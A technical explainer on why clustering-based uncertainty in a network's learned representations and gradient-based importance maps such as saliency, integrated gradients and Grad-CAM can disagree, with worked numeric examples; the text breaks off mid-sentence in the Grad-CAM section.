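# Why uncertainty in a network's learned representations and gradient-based feature importance can disagree

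## Two questions about one region of an input

An image classifier, a neural network that assigns labels to pictures, receives a photograph of a person standing in front of a car and gives its highest score to the label "car". We can ask two questions about the region showing the person. Do the network's internal numbers represent the person as distinct from the car? And does the person affect the score for "car"? Researchers often answer either question with a heatmap, a coloured layer over the photograph in which stronger colours mark higher values. The two heatmaps can look much alike and are easy to confuse.

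Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations*, used such a photograph to compare networks with different training data. Their case concerns only whether the person is distinct, not how the person affects the score for "car". A network might clearly distinguish the person but not use them to score "car", because its training pictures showed people beside cars, bicycles and shop fronts alike. It might distinguish the person and rely on them heavily, if most cars in training had a driver next to them. Or it might merge the person and the car door into one ill-defined patch that could still raise or lower the score.

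Networks rely on things other than the object they label. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) erased one object at a time from photographs, filled the hole with plausible background and compared a classifier's scores. This is an intervention, which means changing or removing part of an input and measuring the effect on the output. In one picture, the score for "keyboard" was 4.67 with the keyboard erased and the monitors left in place, but only 1.99 with the keyboard in place and the monitors erased. In about 34% of cases, the classifier gave an object a higher score when the object was missing than when it was present but one of its usual companions was missing.

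Conversely, a network can respond strongly to something that has no bearing on the output in question. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, warn that when a network detects a horse, its most active internal features may belong to the rider or to nothing relevant. When they switched off selected features inside an object detector, losing "person" features hurt the detection of surfboards more than losing "surfboard" features hurt the detection of people. They expected this because 97% of the surfboards in the training data appeared with a person, while only 5% of the people appeared with a surfboard. A region's importance therefore depends on which output is being explained, while its internal representation is the same for every output.

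### The encoder and the head

A region is any part of an input that we score, such as a pixel, a square patch, an irregularly shaped segment, a short frame of audio, or a token (a word or piece of a word). We can trace where a region's two scores come from by splitting the network into an encoder and a head. The encoder's layers turn the input into feature vectors, which are lists of numbers describing its content. The head's layers turn those vectors into the output. For an input *x*, the whole network computes *f*(*x*) = *h*(*e*(*x*)), where *e* is the encoder and *h* is the head.

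In many networks, the feature vectors keep the layout of the image. A common design cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16, which gives a grid of 14 by 14 positions with one vector at each. The person in the photograph might cover thirty of these positions. Each vector corresponds only loosely to its patch, because deeper layers mix in information from the surroundings. A vector at the person's shoulder can therefore contain some information about the car.

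The head usually reduces this grid to a handful of numbers, and it can discard a great deal of information in doing so. In the classifier that Shetty and colleagues tested, two further layers process the features, and then only the largest value of each feature across all positions enters a final weighted sum. The results are logits, the scores that a last step turns into probabilities. The boundary between encoder and head is partly a convention, because those two further layers could be counted as part of either. Anyone who reports a score for a representation therefore has to name the layer it came from.

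### What the two heatmaps measure

A researcher can find out whether the person is distinct by clustering the feature vectors, which means sorting them into groups of similar vectors. A standard algorithm, k-means, divides vectors from many positions into *K* groups and describes each group by its centroid, the average of its members. The researcher chooses *K*, and the groups are unlabeled. If the vectors at the person's positions mostly fall into a group of their own, the encoder has separated the person from the rest of the scene. The assignment can be hard, with each vector in exactly one group, or soft, with a probability for each group.

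A soft assignment can be clear or ambiguous, and entropy puts a number on the difference. For two outcomes with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the entropy is

*H* = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

The entropy of a region's soft assignment is called its assignment entropy, and it is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Suppose one group consists mainly of vectors from people and another mainly of vectors from car bodies. A region assigned to the "people" group with probability 1 has an entropy of 0. If the probabilities are 0.9 for people and 0.1 for car bodies, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, and if both are 0.5, it is 1 bit, the maximum for two groups. With *K* groups, the maximum is log₂ *K* bits, reached when all are equally probable. A map of assignment entropy over all positions shows where the encoder's description falls between groups.

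Finding out whether the person matters for "car" requires looking at the network's output. The usual tool is the derivative, which measures how fast one quantity changes when another changes slightly. If raising a pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the "car" logit by 0.03, the derivative is about 3. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* explains that a positive value means increasing the pixel's colour value would raise the class score, a negative value means it would lower the score, and a larger absolute value means a stronger effect. The derivatives for all pixels together form the gradient, and a picture of them is a saliency map. A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, so it may not match the effect of erasing the whole person.

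Readers cannot tell the two kinds of map apart by colour alone. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) maps a classifier's uncertainty with a gradient technique that other researchers had developed for saliency maps. Representation scores and importance scores differ in which part of the network enters the calculation. Researchers compute a representation score, such as assignment entropy, from the encoder's feature vectors without using the head. A gradient-based importance score depends on the head because the derivative passes from the chosen output back through it.

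Suppose someone keeps the encoder fixed and replaces the "car" head with one that counts people. The feature vectors and assignment entropies do not change, but the output now depends on the person in the image, who may have been irrelevant before. Boubekki and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their clustering method. It does not use the classifier, so they do not offer it as an explanation of the prediction. The head can still affect the features through training, because when the encoder and head are trained together, the head's task shapes what the encoder learns.

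### Uncertainty of the representation, the prediction and the explanation

The word "uncertainty" causes a good part of the confusion, because the literature attaches it to at least three different objects.

Representation uncertainty describes how ambiguous, variable or unfamiliar a feature vector is. *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (Kirchhof, 2024) illustrates it with two photographs of penguins, one clear and one that could equally show a seal or a beaver. An ordinary encoder maps each photograph to one exact vector, so the later parts of the network receive no separate signal that one of them was ambiguous. To address this, Kirchhof attaches an uncertainty estimate to the vector.

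The vector's position may preserve some of the ambiguity, and assignment entropy relies on this. But a vector between two groups could represent either an ambiguous input or a definite intermediate one, and assignment entropy could be high in both cases. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) discuss an unclear image of a two-digit number that could be 17 or 47. They argue for a distribution with one peak near the clear 17s and another near the clear 47s. A single point halfway between would represent something definite and intermediate rather than uncertainty between the two numbers.

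Kirchhof's estimate is one number for a whole image, whereas a heatmap has one for each position. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026) produce such maps in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*. Their network predicts the feature vectors of hidden patches from the visible ones, and a random variable lets it produce several predictions for the same patch. The resulting uncertainty varies across the image and correlates with the prediction error. They call it "predictive uncertainty", which can be confused with uncertainty about a label, but it is a form of representation uncertainty because the network is predicting feature vectors.

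Predictive uncertainty usually means uncertainty about the final output. For a classifier, a common measure is the entropy of the label probabilities. In the car photograph, the person's region could have an assignment entropy of 1 bit while the network gives "car" a probability of 0.99 and "not car" 0.01, an entropy of only 0.08 bits. A prediction with low uncertainty can still be wrong. In one example from *Saliency Maps*, a widely used network labelled an octopus an eel with a probability of 70%.

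Explanation uncertainty is how much the importance map would change if the weights, the training run or the input were slightly different. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, measure it by adding random noise to the input or to the model's weights, recomputing the map many times and taking the variance of its scores. They scale the total variance by the size of the original map and the number of scores in it, so that different methods are comparable.

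Chiaburu and colleagues added noise to images of handwritten digits and found that, below a certain noise level, the variance of the maps from gradient-based methods stopped falling, although one would expect it to keep shrinking with the noise. The plateau disappeared when they removed the network's ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. The result shows that a sharp-looking map can be unstable, but the size of the effect may not carry over to large classifiers, because they used a small network and averaged over ten images.

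Other choices also change the maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that retraining with a different random seed can change them, because the starting weights and the order of the training data change. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that the feature rankings from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one input, similarly depend on random noise and the number of samples. To account for this variation, a researcher can compute maps from several networks and plot both their average and their variance, as Jeong and colleagues describe in earlier work. A region with a high average and a low variance is reliably important to those networks, but neither number measures how ambiguous the region's feature vector is.

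### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Another pair of terms divides uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, because the input does not contain enough information to settle the answer, as with a blurred figure in front of the car, or because chance plays a part in it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no amount of training data supports a better forecast than 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training, as with a figure in a costume that never appeared in training, and suitable further data would reduce it.

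For predictions there is a standard way to separate the two. One takes several versions of a model that all fit the training data, averages their probabilities and computes the entropy of the average. As Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, set out, this total is the sum of two terms:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the single predictions + disagreement between them.

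Researchers usually interpret the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. If two models each assign 50% to "car" and 50% to "van", the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one model is certain of "car" and the other is certain of "van", their average prediction is still 50% each and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

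Criticism of this reading is well founded. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) show that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several quantities that are not generally equal, and that the two terms of the sum can be poor estimates of the uncertainty that more data would and would not resolve.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a small example to show that more data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty. Inputs are of two kinds, 0 and 1. The training examples are all of kind 0, and their labels are fair coin flips. The label for kind 1 equals a hidden bit that has no influence on kind 0. A model's uncertainty about the kind 1 label is then one bit, all of it epistemic under the standard measure. A million more examples of kind 0 would not reduce this uncertainty, but a single example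 of kind 1 would remove it. "Limited training" therefore has to cover the kind of data as well as the amount. For example, more pictures of empty cars may not settle how a network treats a person in front of a car.

Recent work by Sale and others, cited by Alamri and colleagues, blames the failures on particular mathematical frameworks and not on the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty itself. The distinction remains useful as a rough label for where an uncertainty comes from, and it applies to representations, predictions and explanations. Chiaburu and colleagues, for instance, use noise in the weights to represent epistemic uncertainty about an explanation and noise in the input to represent aleatoric uncertainty. For representations, Kirchhof found that learned uncertainty estimates correlated with disagreement among about fifty human annotators per image, which points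 to an aleatoric source. Assignment entropy from a single encoder does not separate the two, because it is the same whether the person's vectors fall between two groups because the photograph is blurred or because the training data included too few people.

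## Measuring how uncertain a representation is about a region

Computing an assignment entropy for the person in the car photograph requires grouping feature vectors into clusters and then converting each vector's position among the clusters into probabilities. Choices made in both steps change the resulting map. Other methods avoid clusters by training a small extra network to estimate the uncertainty, or by generating several versions of a feature vector and measuring how much they differ.

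### Clustering the activations

Boubekki and colleagues call their clustering method Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations (NAVE). *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) introduced an earlier version, Neuro-Activated Superpixels (NAS), to group pixels into larger areas for averaging a saliency map.

Both methods work on activations, the numbers that a layer outputs for a given input. Take a ResNet18, a small image network, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The network's last three blocks of layers output grids of 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and 7 by 7 positions. Each position holds 128, 256 or 512 numbers respectively, and this count is the block's number of channels. The procedure is then as follows:

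1. Run the image through the encoder and keep the activations of the chosen layers.
2. Enlarge every grid to a common size, for example 28 by 28, by interpolating between neighbouring vectors.
3. Within each layer, divide the vector at each position by its length, so that all vectors have length 1.
4. Divide it again by 1 + *c*, where *c* is the layer's number of channels.
5. Join the vectors from all layers at each position into one long vector, here of 128 + 256 + 512 = 896 numbers.
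6. Run k-means on the long vectors and colour each position of the image by its cluster.

K-means starts with *K* initial centroids, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. A researcher can run it on a single image or on many images at once. With many images, each cluster has the same colour in every image, which makes it easier to work out what the cluster contains.

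Steps 3 and 4 control how much each layer contributes to the distances. Without step 3, a layer with large activations would dominate. Step 4 then scales down the layers with many channels, which are usually the deep ones. K-means compares squared distances summed over layers, so in the ResNet18 example the 128-channel block has (513/129)² ≈ 15.8 times the weight of the 512-channel block. When Boubekki and colleagues removed both steps from NAS, the segments from two ResNets became less meaningful, while those from VGG16 remained good. The steps make no difference for the vision transformer they used, because all its layers output vectors of the same size and scale.

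NAVE gives each position a hard label, so a position on the person's shoulder that was nearly tied between clusters 3 and 4 looks the same on the map as one that clearly belonged to cluster 3. In one figure, Boubekki and colleagues colour each position by its closeness to three centroids, so intermediate positions get mixed colours. This is close to a soft assignment, but it does not give probabilities or an entropy.

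### From distances to probabilities

To get a soft assignment, we can keep NAVE's centroids and add one more step. Let *d*ₖ be the distance from a region's vector to centroid *k*. A common choice gives cluster *k* the probability

*p*ₖ = exp(−*β* *d*ₖ²) / Σⱼ exp(−*β* *d*ⱼ²),

where the sum runs over all *K* clusters. The nearest centroid gets the highest probability, and the positive number *β* sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. The assignment entropy is then

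*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ.

The formula above is a special case of a Gaussian mixture model, which treats each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre, width and share of the data, and computes the probability that each cloud produced a given vector. If all clouds have the same share and the same width *σ* in every direction, these probabilities reduce to the formula with *β* = 1/(2*σ*²). K-means similarly assumes that each cluster forms a sphere around its centroid, as *A Survey on Deep Clustering* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out. If one cluster is tight and its neighbour is wide, a vector halfway between their centroids probably belongs to the wide one, but the formula gives both clusters equal probability.

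For a given *β*, the probabilities depend only on the differences between squared distances. For two clusters, the ratio *p*₁/*p*₂ equals exp(*β*(*d*₂² − *d*₁²)). If the squared distances are 1 and 2, then with *β* = 1 the nearer cluster gets a probability of 0.73 and the entropy is 0.84 bits. With *β* = 5, the probability is 0.993 and the entropy is 0.06 bits, and with *β* = 0.1 the entropy is nearly 1 bit. The researcher's choice of *β* can therefore make the same vector look ambiguous or clear.

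The right value of *β* also depends on the scale of the distances. In the ResNet18 example, the squared distance between a long vector and a centroid cannot exceed about 0.0003 after step 4. With *β* = 1, all the probabilities would be practically equal, so the map would show maximum entropy everywhere. A more sensible starting point is *β* = 1/(2*σ*²), where *σ*² is estimated from the data as the average squared distance between vectors and their own centroids, divided by the number of coordinates.

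*A Comprehensive Approach to Mode Clustering* (Chen, Genovese and Wasserman, 2014) computes soft cluster assignments without converting distances into probabilities. Each cluster corresponds to a peak of a density estimated from the data. A hypothetical random walk starts at the vector in question and jumps between nearby data points until it reaches a peak. The soft assignment is the probability of reaching each peak first, and a single matrix calculation gives all of these probabilities without simulating the walk. The user still has to choose the bandwidth, which determines what counts as nearby.

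Entropy is one summary of a soft assignment. Another is the margin, the difference between the two highest probabilities. With more than two clusters, these measures can disagree. Chen and colleagues give the assignment (0.01, 0.8, 0.01, 0.08, 0.1) as an example of high confidence in the second cluster. Its entropy is 1.01 bits, slightly more than that of a perfect tie between two clusters, but its margin is 0.7, compared with 0 for the tie. This happens because entropy includes the probability spread thinly over many clusters, while the margin depends only on the top two. Plotting both measures helps to find regions that the encoder places between two groups.

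### Ambiguity and instability

Chen and colleagues separate two reasons a soft assignment can be uncertain. Population-level uncertainty would remain even if we knew the true distribution of the data, because some points would lie near a boundary between clusters and should get similar probabilities for both. Sample-level uncertainty arises because we estimate the distribution from a sample, and a different sample would have produced different clusters.

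A region of a feature map is ambiguous if its vector lies between cluster centroids. It is unstable if its cluster assignment changes when the researcher reruns the clustering with another random seed, another value of *K* or another set of images. This instability covers more than sample-level uncertainty, because it also depends on the seed and *K*, which the researcher chooses.

The entropy from one run measures only ambiguity. To also measure instability, a researcher can repeat the clustering, match the clusters across runs (since cluster 2 in one run may be cluster 5 in the next) and average each region's probabilities. The entropy of these averaged probabilities splits into two parts, as predictive uncertainty does, with clustering runs in place of models. The average entropy of the single runs measures ambiguity, and the disagreement between runs measures instability. This requires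 the same *K* in every run. To compare different values of *K*, a researcher can instead count how often two positions end up in the same cluster.

Ambiguity and instability often occur together, because a small shift of the centroids can flip the hard label of a vector near a boundary. But an assignment can also be unstable without being ambiguous. Suppose an image has a large, even sky, and *K* is high enough that k-means splits the sky's vectors into two clusters. No split fits the data better than another, so the cut may go left to right in one run and top to bottom in the next. A vector far from the cut in both runs has a clear assignment each time, but it shares its cluster with different vectors.

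Boubekki and colleagues overlaid ten NAS segmentations of the same image, computed with different starting centroids. The segment borders moved from run to run, although a common average segmentation remained visible. With NAVE, they noticed no significant variance between runs, but they still list the dependence on the starting centroids as the main limitation. Hierarchical clustering, which merges the most similar vectors step by step, takes longer to compute but gives the same result every time, regardless of the random seed. Its labels may still be unstable, because they could change with a different *K* or a different set of images.

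### Speech frames that fall between clusters

The most detailed measurement of assignment entropy comes from work on speech. Many speech encoders learn by predicting which cluster each short frame of hidden audio belongs to. The targets are usually hard labels from k-means. In *S-JEPA*, Ioannides, Kieback and colleagues (2026) replaced these labels with probabilities from a Gaussian mixture, so a frame between two sounds could keep some probability for each. They trained the network on about 83,000 hours of English speech. In the first phase, the mixture had 100 components and was fitted to simple acoustic features. In the second, it had 500 components and was fitted to the encoder's own features, and it was updated as those features changed during training.

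Ioannides and colleagues then computed the entropy of the predicted cluster probabilities for about 153,000 frames of 20 milliseconds each, taken from 500 recordings that the network had not seen, with no audio hidden. With *K* = 500, the entropy could range from 0 to about 9 bits. The distribution had two peaks, one below 0.3 bits and one near 1 bit, and 36.6% of the frames had an entropy above 1 bit. They interpret the upper peak as two-way ties between clusters, and take it as evidence that soft targets preserve an ambiguity that hard targets would remove.

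The two peaks show that the network is not somewhat uncertain about everything, which would have produced a single broad hump. They are weaker evidence of ties, because an entropy of 1 bit fits both a tie and a clear favourite with many weak rivals, as in Chen's example. In the one recording that Ioannides and colleagues trace frame by frame, the highest probability falls to between 0.3 and 0.45 near word boundaries while the second highest rises. When the highest probability is at most 0.45, at least three clusters must share the probability, and the entropy must be at least 1.37 bits. These frames are therefore ambiguous, but they are not two-way ties.

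How to interpret the uncertainty also depends on what the competing clusters represent. Ioannides and colleagues observe that the most probable cluster changes faster than the phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. With 500 clusters, two of them may represent slightly different versions of the same vowel. A tie between them would count as 1 bit of uncertainty even though the vowel is not in doubt.

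Another complication is that these entropies come from a trained cluster head, a small network that outputs cluster probabilities, rather than from distances to centroids. Lu and colleagues describe such heads as the main alternative to running k-means on finished features. When the head cannot tell inputs apart, training pulls its output for them towards the average of their targets. If half of those targets are firmly cluster A and half are firmly cluster B, every target has an entropy of 0, but the head's best output has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy can therefore reflect the head's difficulty in predicting the cluster as well as the ambiguity of the frame. A network trained on hard labels would give soft outputs for the same reason, so the evidence for soft targets needs a comparison with a matched hard-label network. Ioannides and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

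Other training objectives lower the assignment entropy. Lu and colleagues describe IMSAT, which rewards the network for spreading the data evenly over the clusters and for assigning each input unambiguously to one cluster. A low assignment entropy from such a head partly reflects the training objective, so entropies from two differently trained heads are not comparable, even with the same *K*.

### Learning an uncertainty score from the features

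Clustering measures how ambiguous a representation is relative to a set of groups. Another option, the subject of Kirchhof's thesis, is to train a network to output an uncertainty estimate directly.

In one version, the network describes each image by a probability distribution over possible feature vectors. The distribution has a centre and a width, and a wider distribution means that more feature vectors are compatible with the image. Nobody can observe the correct width, so the network learns it indirectly. During training, it draws samples from the distributions, and the objective pulls samples from two crops of the same image together and pushes samples from different images apart.

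Kirchhof proves that this method can recover the correct uncertainty under certain conditions. The proof assumes that each image comes from a hidden vector through a process that loses information, so several hidden vectors could have produced the same image. The training objective then reaches its minimum only when the predicted distributions over those hidden vectors match the true ones, up to a rotation of the whole space. The proof also requires the true distributions to belong to the family that the network can output, although the method still worked in experiments with artificial data when they did not. Distributions in that family have a single peak, so they could not properly represent the unclear number that is either 17 or 47.

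In the simpler version, a small network takes the encoder's feature vector for an image and predicts the classifier's loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's output is. If the vectors for blurred or tightly cropped images tend to lead to errors, the small network learns to predict a high loss for such vectors.

Learning good feature vectors and estimating their uncertainty can interfere with each other. Kirchhof compared eleven methods on two kinds of network and found a trade-off between the two tasks in 15 of the 22 combinations. The solution was to block the small network's training signal from reaching the encoder. This leaves the encoder unchanged, so the score describes an existing representation. Training also took little compute. With stored feature vectors, the small network could process 92 million images in about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

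Predicted loss depends more on the classifier head than assignment entropy does. The small network that predicts it needs only the feature vector as input, but it was trained on the errors of a particular head. If that head had been trained to tell penguins from seals, an image that could show either would get a high score. The same image might get a low score if the head only had to tell animals from vehicles.

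To check such scores without asking people about every image, Kirchhof pairs each test image with the image whose feature vector is most similar. If the two belong to different classes, the test image's vector counts as wrong. The result is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong vector has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Across all the networks in the comparison, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.80 with how well the scores matched disagreement among human annotators on five datasets. Networks that did well on it also tended to give a cropped image a higher uncertainty than the original.

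These checks support using the score to measure how ambiguous an image is. A user who wants a warning about unfamiliar images needs another measure, because the scores followed the same distribution on datasets the network had never seen as on the training data. Kirchhof considers this an advantage, because giving every new image a high uncertainty would hide the differences between clear and unclear ones.

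How well the scores transfer depends on the kind of image. In *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation*, Kondylatos, Bountos and colleagues (2025) trained loss predictors on satellite images of Europe and aerial photographs of France, and compared them with Kirchhof's, which were trained on everyday photographs. They tested both on other datasets, including ones of tree species in Chile and New Zealand and floating debris at sea.

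A satellite image usually contains several kinds of land, so Kondylatos and colleagues replaced the single class in the neighbour test with measures of how well two images' labels agree. One measure is whether the nearest neighbour contains all the classes in the original image, and another compares the classes patch by patch. The predictors trained on satellite and aerial images beat both chance and the ones trained on everyday photographs on almost every measure. The exception was the most lenient measure, which is whether two images share at least one class. Nearly all neighbours shared one, so there were too few failures to predict.

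They also tested whether the scores were useful for new tasks. They trained classifiers for those tasks, gradually removed the images with the highest uncertainty scores, and checked whether the classifiers' average loss on the remaining images fell. Higher scores consistently corresponded to higher losses.

The poor transfer from everyday photographs came from the uncertainty predictor rather than the encoder, since the feature vectors transferred about equally well in both cases. An encoder can therefore remain useful on a new kind of image even when its uncertainty scores are no longer reliable. The scores also depended on resolution, and worked best when a pixel covered a similar area of ground in training and in use.

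Kirchhof's scores and the satellite tests apply to whole images or tiles. Kondylatos and colleagues also use their predictors to produce maps, but agreement between neighbouring images does not show that a map highlights the right part of an image, which has to be tested within single images.

### Sampling several predictions for a patch

Giakoumoglou and colleagues ran such a test on their network for predicting hidden patches (also called S-JEPA, but unrelated to the speech network). In their example, a gap in a street scene between pavement, a parked car and open sky could contain a fire hydrant, a pedestrian or a traffic signal.

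The random variable that makes the predictions for such a gap differ is a list of 128 numbers. The network computes a mean and a width for each number from the visible patches, draws the numbers accordingly and passes them to the predictor along with the visible patches. There is one such list for the whole image, not one for each patch, and Giakoumoglou and colleagues name this as a limitation. A single draw changes the predictions for all patches together. After 50 draws, the uncertainty of patch *p* is

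*U*ₚ = average over coordinates *j* of the variance of coordinate *j* across the draws.

Unlike assignment entropy, this quantity measures how hard it is to predict a patch's vector from its surroundings. An unusual sticker on a car door is hard to predict from the rest of the door, but the encoder may represent it very clearly once it is visible. A blurred piece of sky may be easy to predict even though it contains little that the encoder could assign to a definite group.

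Across patches pooled from 3,000 images, the rank correlation between *U*ₚ and prediction error was 0.33. Within single images, it averaged only 0.16 and was positive in 76% of them. Much of the pooled correlation therefore comes from differences between images, so *U*ₚ is better at identifying images that are hard to predict than at finding the hard places in an image. For the published heatmaps, the predictor received images with nothing hidden, and the average within-image correlation with error was lower still, at 0.08. Giakoumoglou and colleagues conclude that the measure does not reliably locate errors.

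The draws also varied too little compared with the actual errors. Multiplying the spread by a single factor, fitted on separate images, reduced the calibration error (the gap between how often true values were predicted to fall below given limits and how often they did) from 0.18 to 0.07. This rescaling does not change which patches rank highest. Results with 5 draws were about as good as with 50. The heatmaps are scaled separately for each image, so the brightest patch in an easy image looks as uncertain as the brightest patch in a hard one.

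### Where the scores go wrong

All the clustering scores depend on *β*, and the statistically motivated choice of *β* works badly in high dimensions. For example, suppose two round clouds of vectors have the same width *σ*, and their centroids differ by *σ*/2 in every coordinate. The statistically motivated choice is then *β* = 1/(2*σ*²), and the logarithm of *p*₁/*p*₂ for a vector from the first cloud is on average *D*/8, where *D* is the number of coordinates. With 16 coordinates, this average is 2, which corresponds to a *p*₁ of 0.88 and an entropy of about 0.53 bits. With 768 coordinates, a common size for vision transformers, the average is 96. The entropy is then practically zero, and nearly the whole map is blank.

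Many coordinates in a trained network vary together, but the formula treats each one as independent evidence. It therefore counts the same evidence repeatedly and produces more certainty than is justified. A smaller *β* brings back the intermediate values, but the width of the clusters no longer determines *β*, so the researcher needs another reason for choosing it, such as agreement with human judgements of which regions are unclear. If the ranking of regions changes with *β*, a map made with a single value gives little information about which regions are more uncertain.

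The number of clusters causes a similar problem. If *K* increases and k-means splits the "people" cluster into two with nearby centroids, a vector that clearly belonged to people may now have a probability of 0.5 for each. Its entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit although the encoder has not changed. Dividing by the maximum entropy, log₂ *K*, does not make values comparable across different *K*, since a two-way tie then scores 0.43 with 5 clusters and 0.11 with 500.

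No single value of *K* is correct. Boubekki and colleagues measured how often NAVE's best-fitting segment matched a labelled object, judging a match by the overlap between the boxes around the two. For a small vision transformer, five clusters did better than seven on one collection of photographs (68.7% against 66.0%) but worse on another (64.1% against 66.1%).

The choice of layers matters as much. Shallow layers give segments that follow edges and colours, and deep layers give simpler, more abstract ones. When Boubekki and colleagues include shallow layers in NAS, the person in front of the car gets a separate segment with five clusters. When they use only the three deepest of their five levels, this happens only with ten clusters. The speech network of Ioannides and colleagues selects its layer automatically by measuring how many independent directions the features use, and it switched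 to a deeper layer during training. Entropies computed before and after the switch would refer to different sets of clusters.

Dividing each vector by its length also removes information. In an early method, Kirchhof used the feature vector's length to measure certainty, because it tends to grow with the number of recognisable features in an image, though later work suggests that this may be a by-product of training. NAVE's normalisation gives a patch with very weak activations a vector as long as that of a patch with strong ones. If the weak activations are mostly noise, normalising amplifies the noise, and a blank wall can appear to have a definite assignment.

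Some high entropy values appear only because of the enlargement in step 2. Suppose one cell of a 7 by 7 grid lies on the person and its vector equals the "people" centroid, while the next cell lies on the car and its vector equals the "car bodies" centroid. Both cells have a clear assignment. Interpolation fills the space between them with mixtures of the two vectors, and the mixture halfway is equally far from both centroids, so its entropy is 1 bit. This creates a band of high entropy along the person's outline that was not in the encoder's output. Neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart in a 224-pixel image, so the band can be wide.

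A simple check is to compute the entropy on the layer's own grid, then enlarge the map by repeating each value instead of interpolating. Boubekki and colleagues recommend enlarging the final NAS labels this way. Any edge entropy that remains may be real, since a deep layer's vector at the border of the person combines information from both sides.

A low assignment entropy does not mean that the input is familiar, because the entropy depends on how the distances to the centroids compare with one another, not on how large they are. With centroids at 0 and 2 on a line and *β* = 1, a vector at 0 has an entropy of 0.13 bits. A vector at −10 is unlike anything in either cluster, but its entropy is practically 0 because it is so much closer to one centroid than to the other. Normalising the vectors limits the effect because they can no longer lie arbitrarily far out. Showing the distance to the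 nearest centroid next to the entropy would reveal such cases.

Neither remedy works if the encoder places an unfamiliar object close to a centroid. A mannequin beside the car could produce almost the same vectors as a person, even if no mannequin appeared in training. Its entropy would be low, it would be close to the "people" centroid, and repeated clustering would put it in the same cluster each time. The vectors don't capture the difference between the mannequin and a person, so no score computed from them alone can recover it.

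## Measuring how much a region drives the output with gradients

Gradient-based scores depend on the head, unlike assignment entropy. Researchers compute these scores in several ways, and the resulting maps can rank the same two regions in opposite orders.

A small function makes the differences easy to follow. Let *x*₁ be the strength of a car-like pattern in the car's region and *x*₂ the strength of a person-like pattern in the person's region. Suppose the network computes the "car" logit as

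*z*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 4 · min(*x*₁, 1) + *x*₂.

The car pattern adds 4 points to the logit per unit of strength up to a strength of 1, and nothing more beyond that. The person pattern adds 1 point per unit. In our photograph, *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1, so the logit is 5. Removing the car pattern lowers it to 1, while removing the person pattern lowers it to 4.

### Four scores for the same two regions

The plain gradient consists of the derivatives ∂*z*/∂*x*₁ and ∂*z*/∂*x*₂ at the input. The function is flat in *x*₁ near *x*₁ = 2, so the car's region scores 0, while the person's region scores 1. These scores measure local sensitivity, which is how much *z* responds to a slight change in each input.

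Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the region's own value to measure what the region contributes. This gives 2 · 0 = 0 for the car and 1 · 1 = 1 for the person. A region with the value zero always scores zero, however steep the slope. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which compares such methods for language models, points out that a model may be sensitive to the word at some position, but whether the word mattered for the prediction also depends on its vector. The product is an exact share of the output only for special functions, such as a weighted sum without a constant term. Here the two scores add up to 1, although the logit is 5.

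Integrated gradients also aims at a share, but it adds up slopes along a whole path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline input *x*′ that stands for the absence of any content, such as a black image, and move in a straight line from there to the real input *x*:

IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) · ∫₀¹ ∂*z*/∂*xᵢ* (*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)) d*t*.

With the baseline (0, 0), the path runs through the points (2*t*, *t*). The car's slope is 4 in the first half of the path and 0 in the second, so it averages 2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the car a score of 4. The person's slope is 1 throughout and the distance is 1, so the person's score is 1. The scores add up to 5, which is exactly the change in the logit between baseline and input. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In practice, software approximates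 the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

The result depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 0), the path never crosses the sloping part of the function, so the car scores 0. Reasonable methods can also divide the same change differently. For min(*x*₁, *x*₂) with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁. A method from game theory that averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

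Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, differentiates the logit with respect to the encoder's features instead of the pixels. Let *A*ₖ(*i*) be the value of channel *k* at position *i*, and let *Z* be the number of positions. Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight, the average of its derivatives over all positions, and then adds up the weighted channels at each position:

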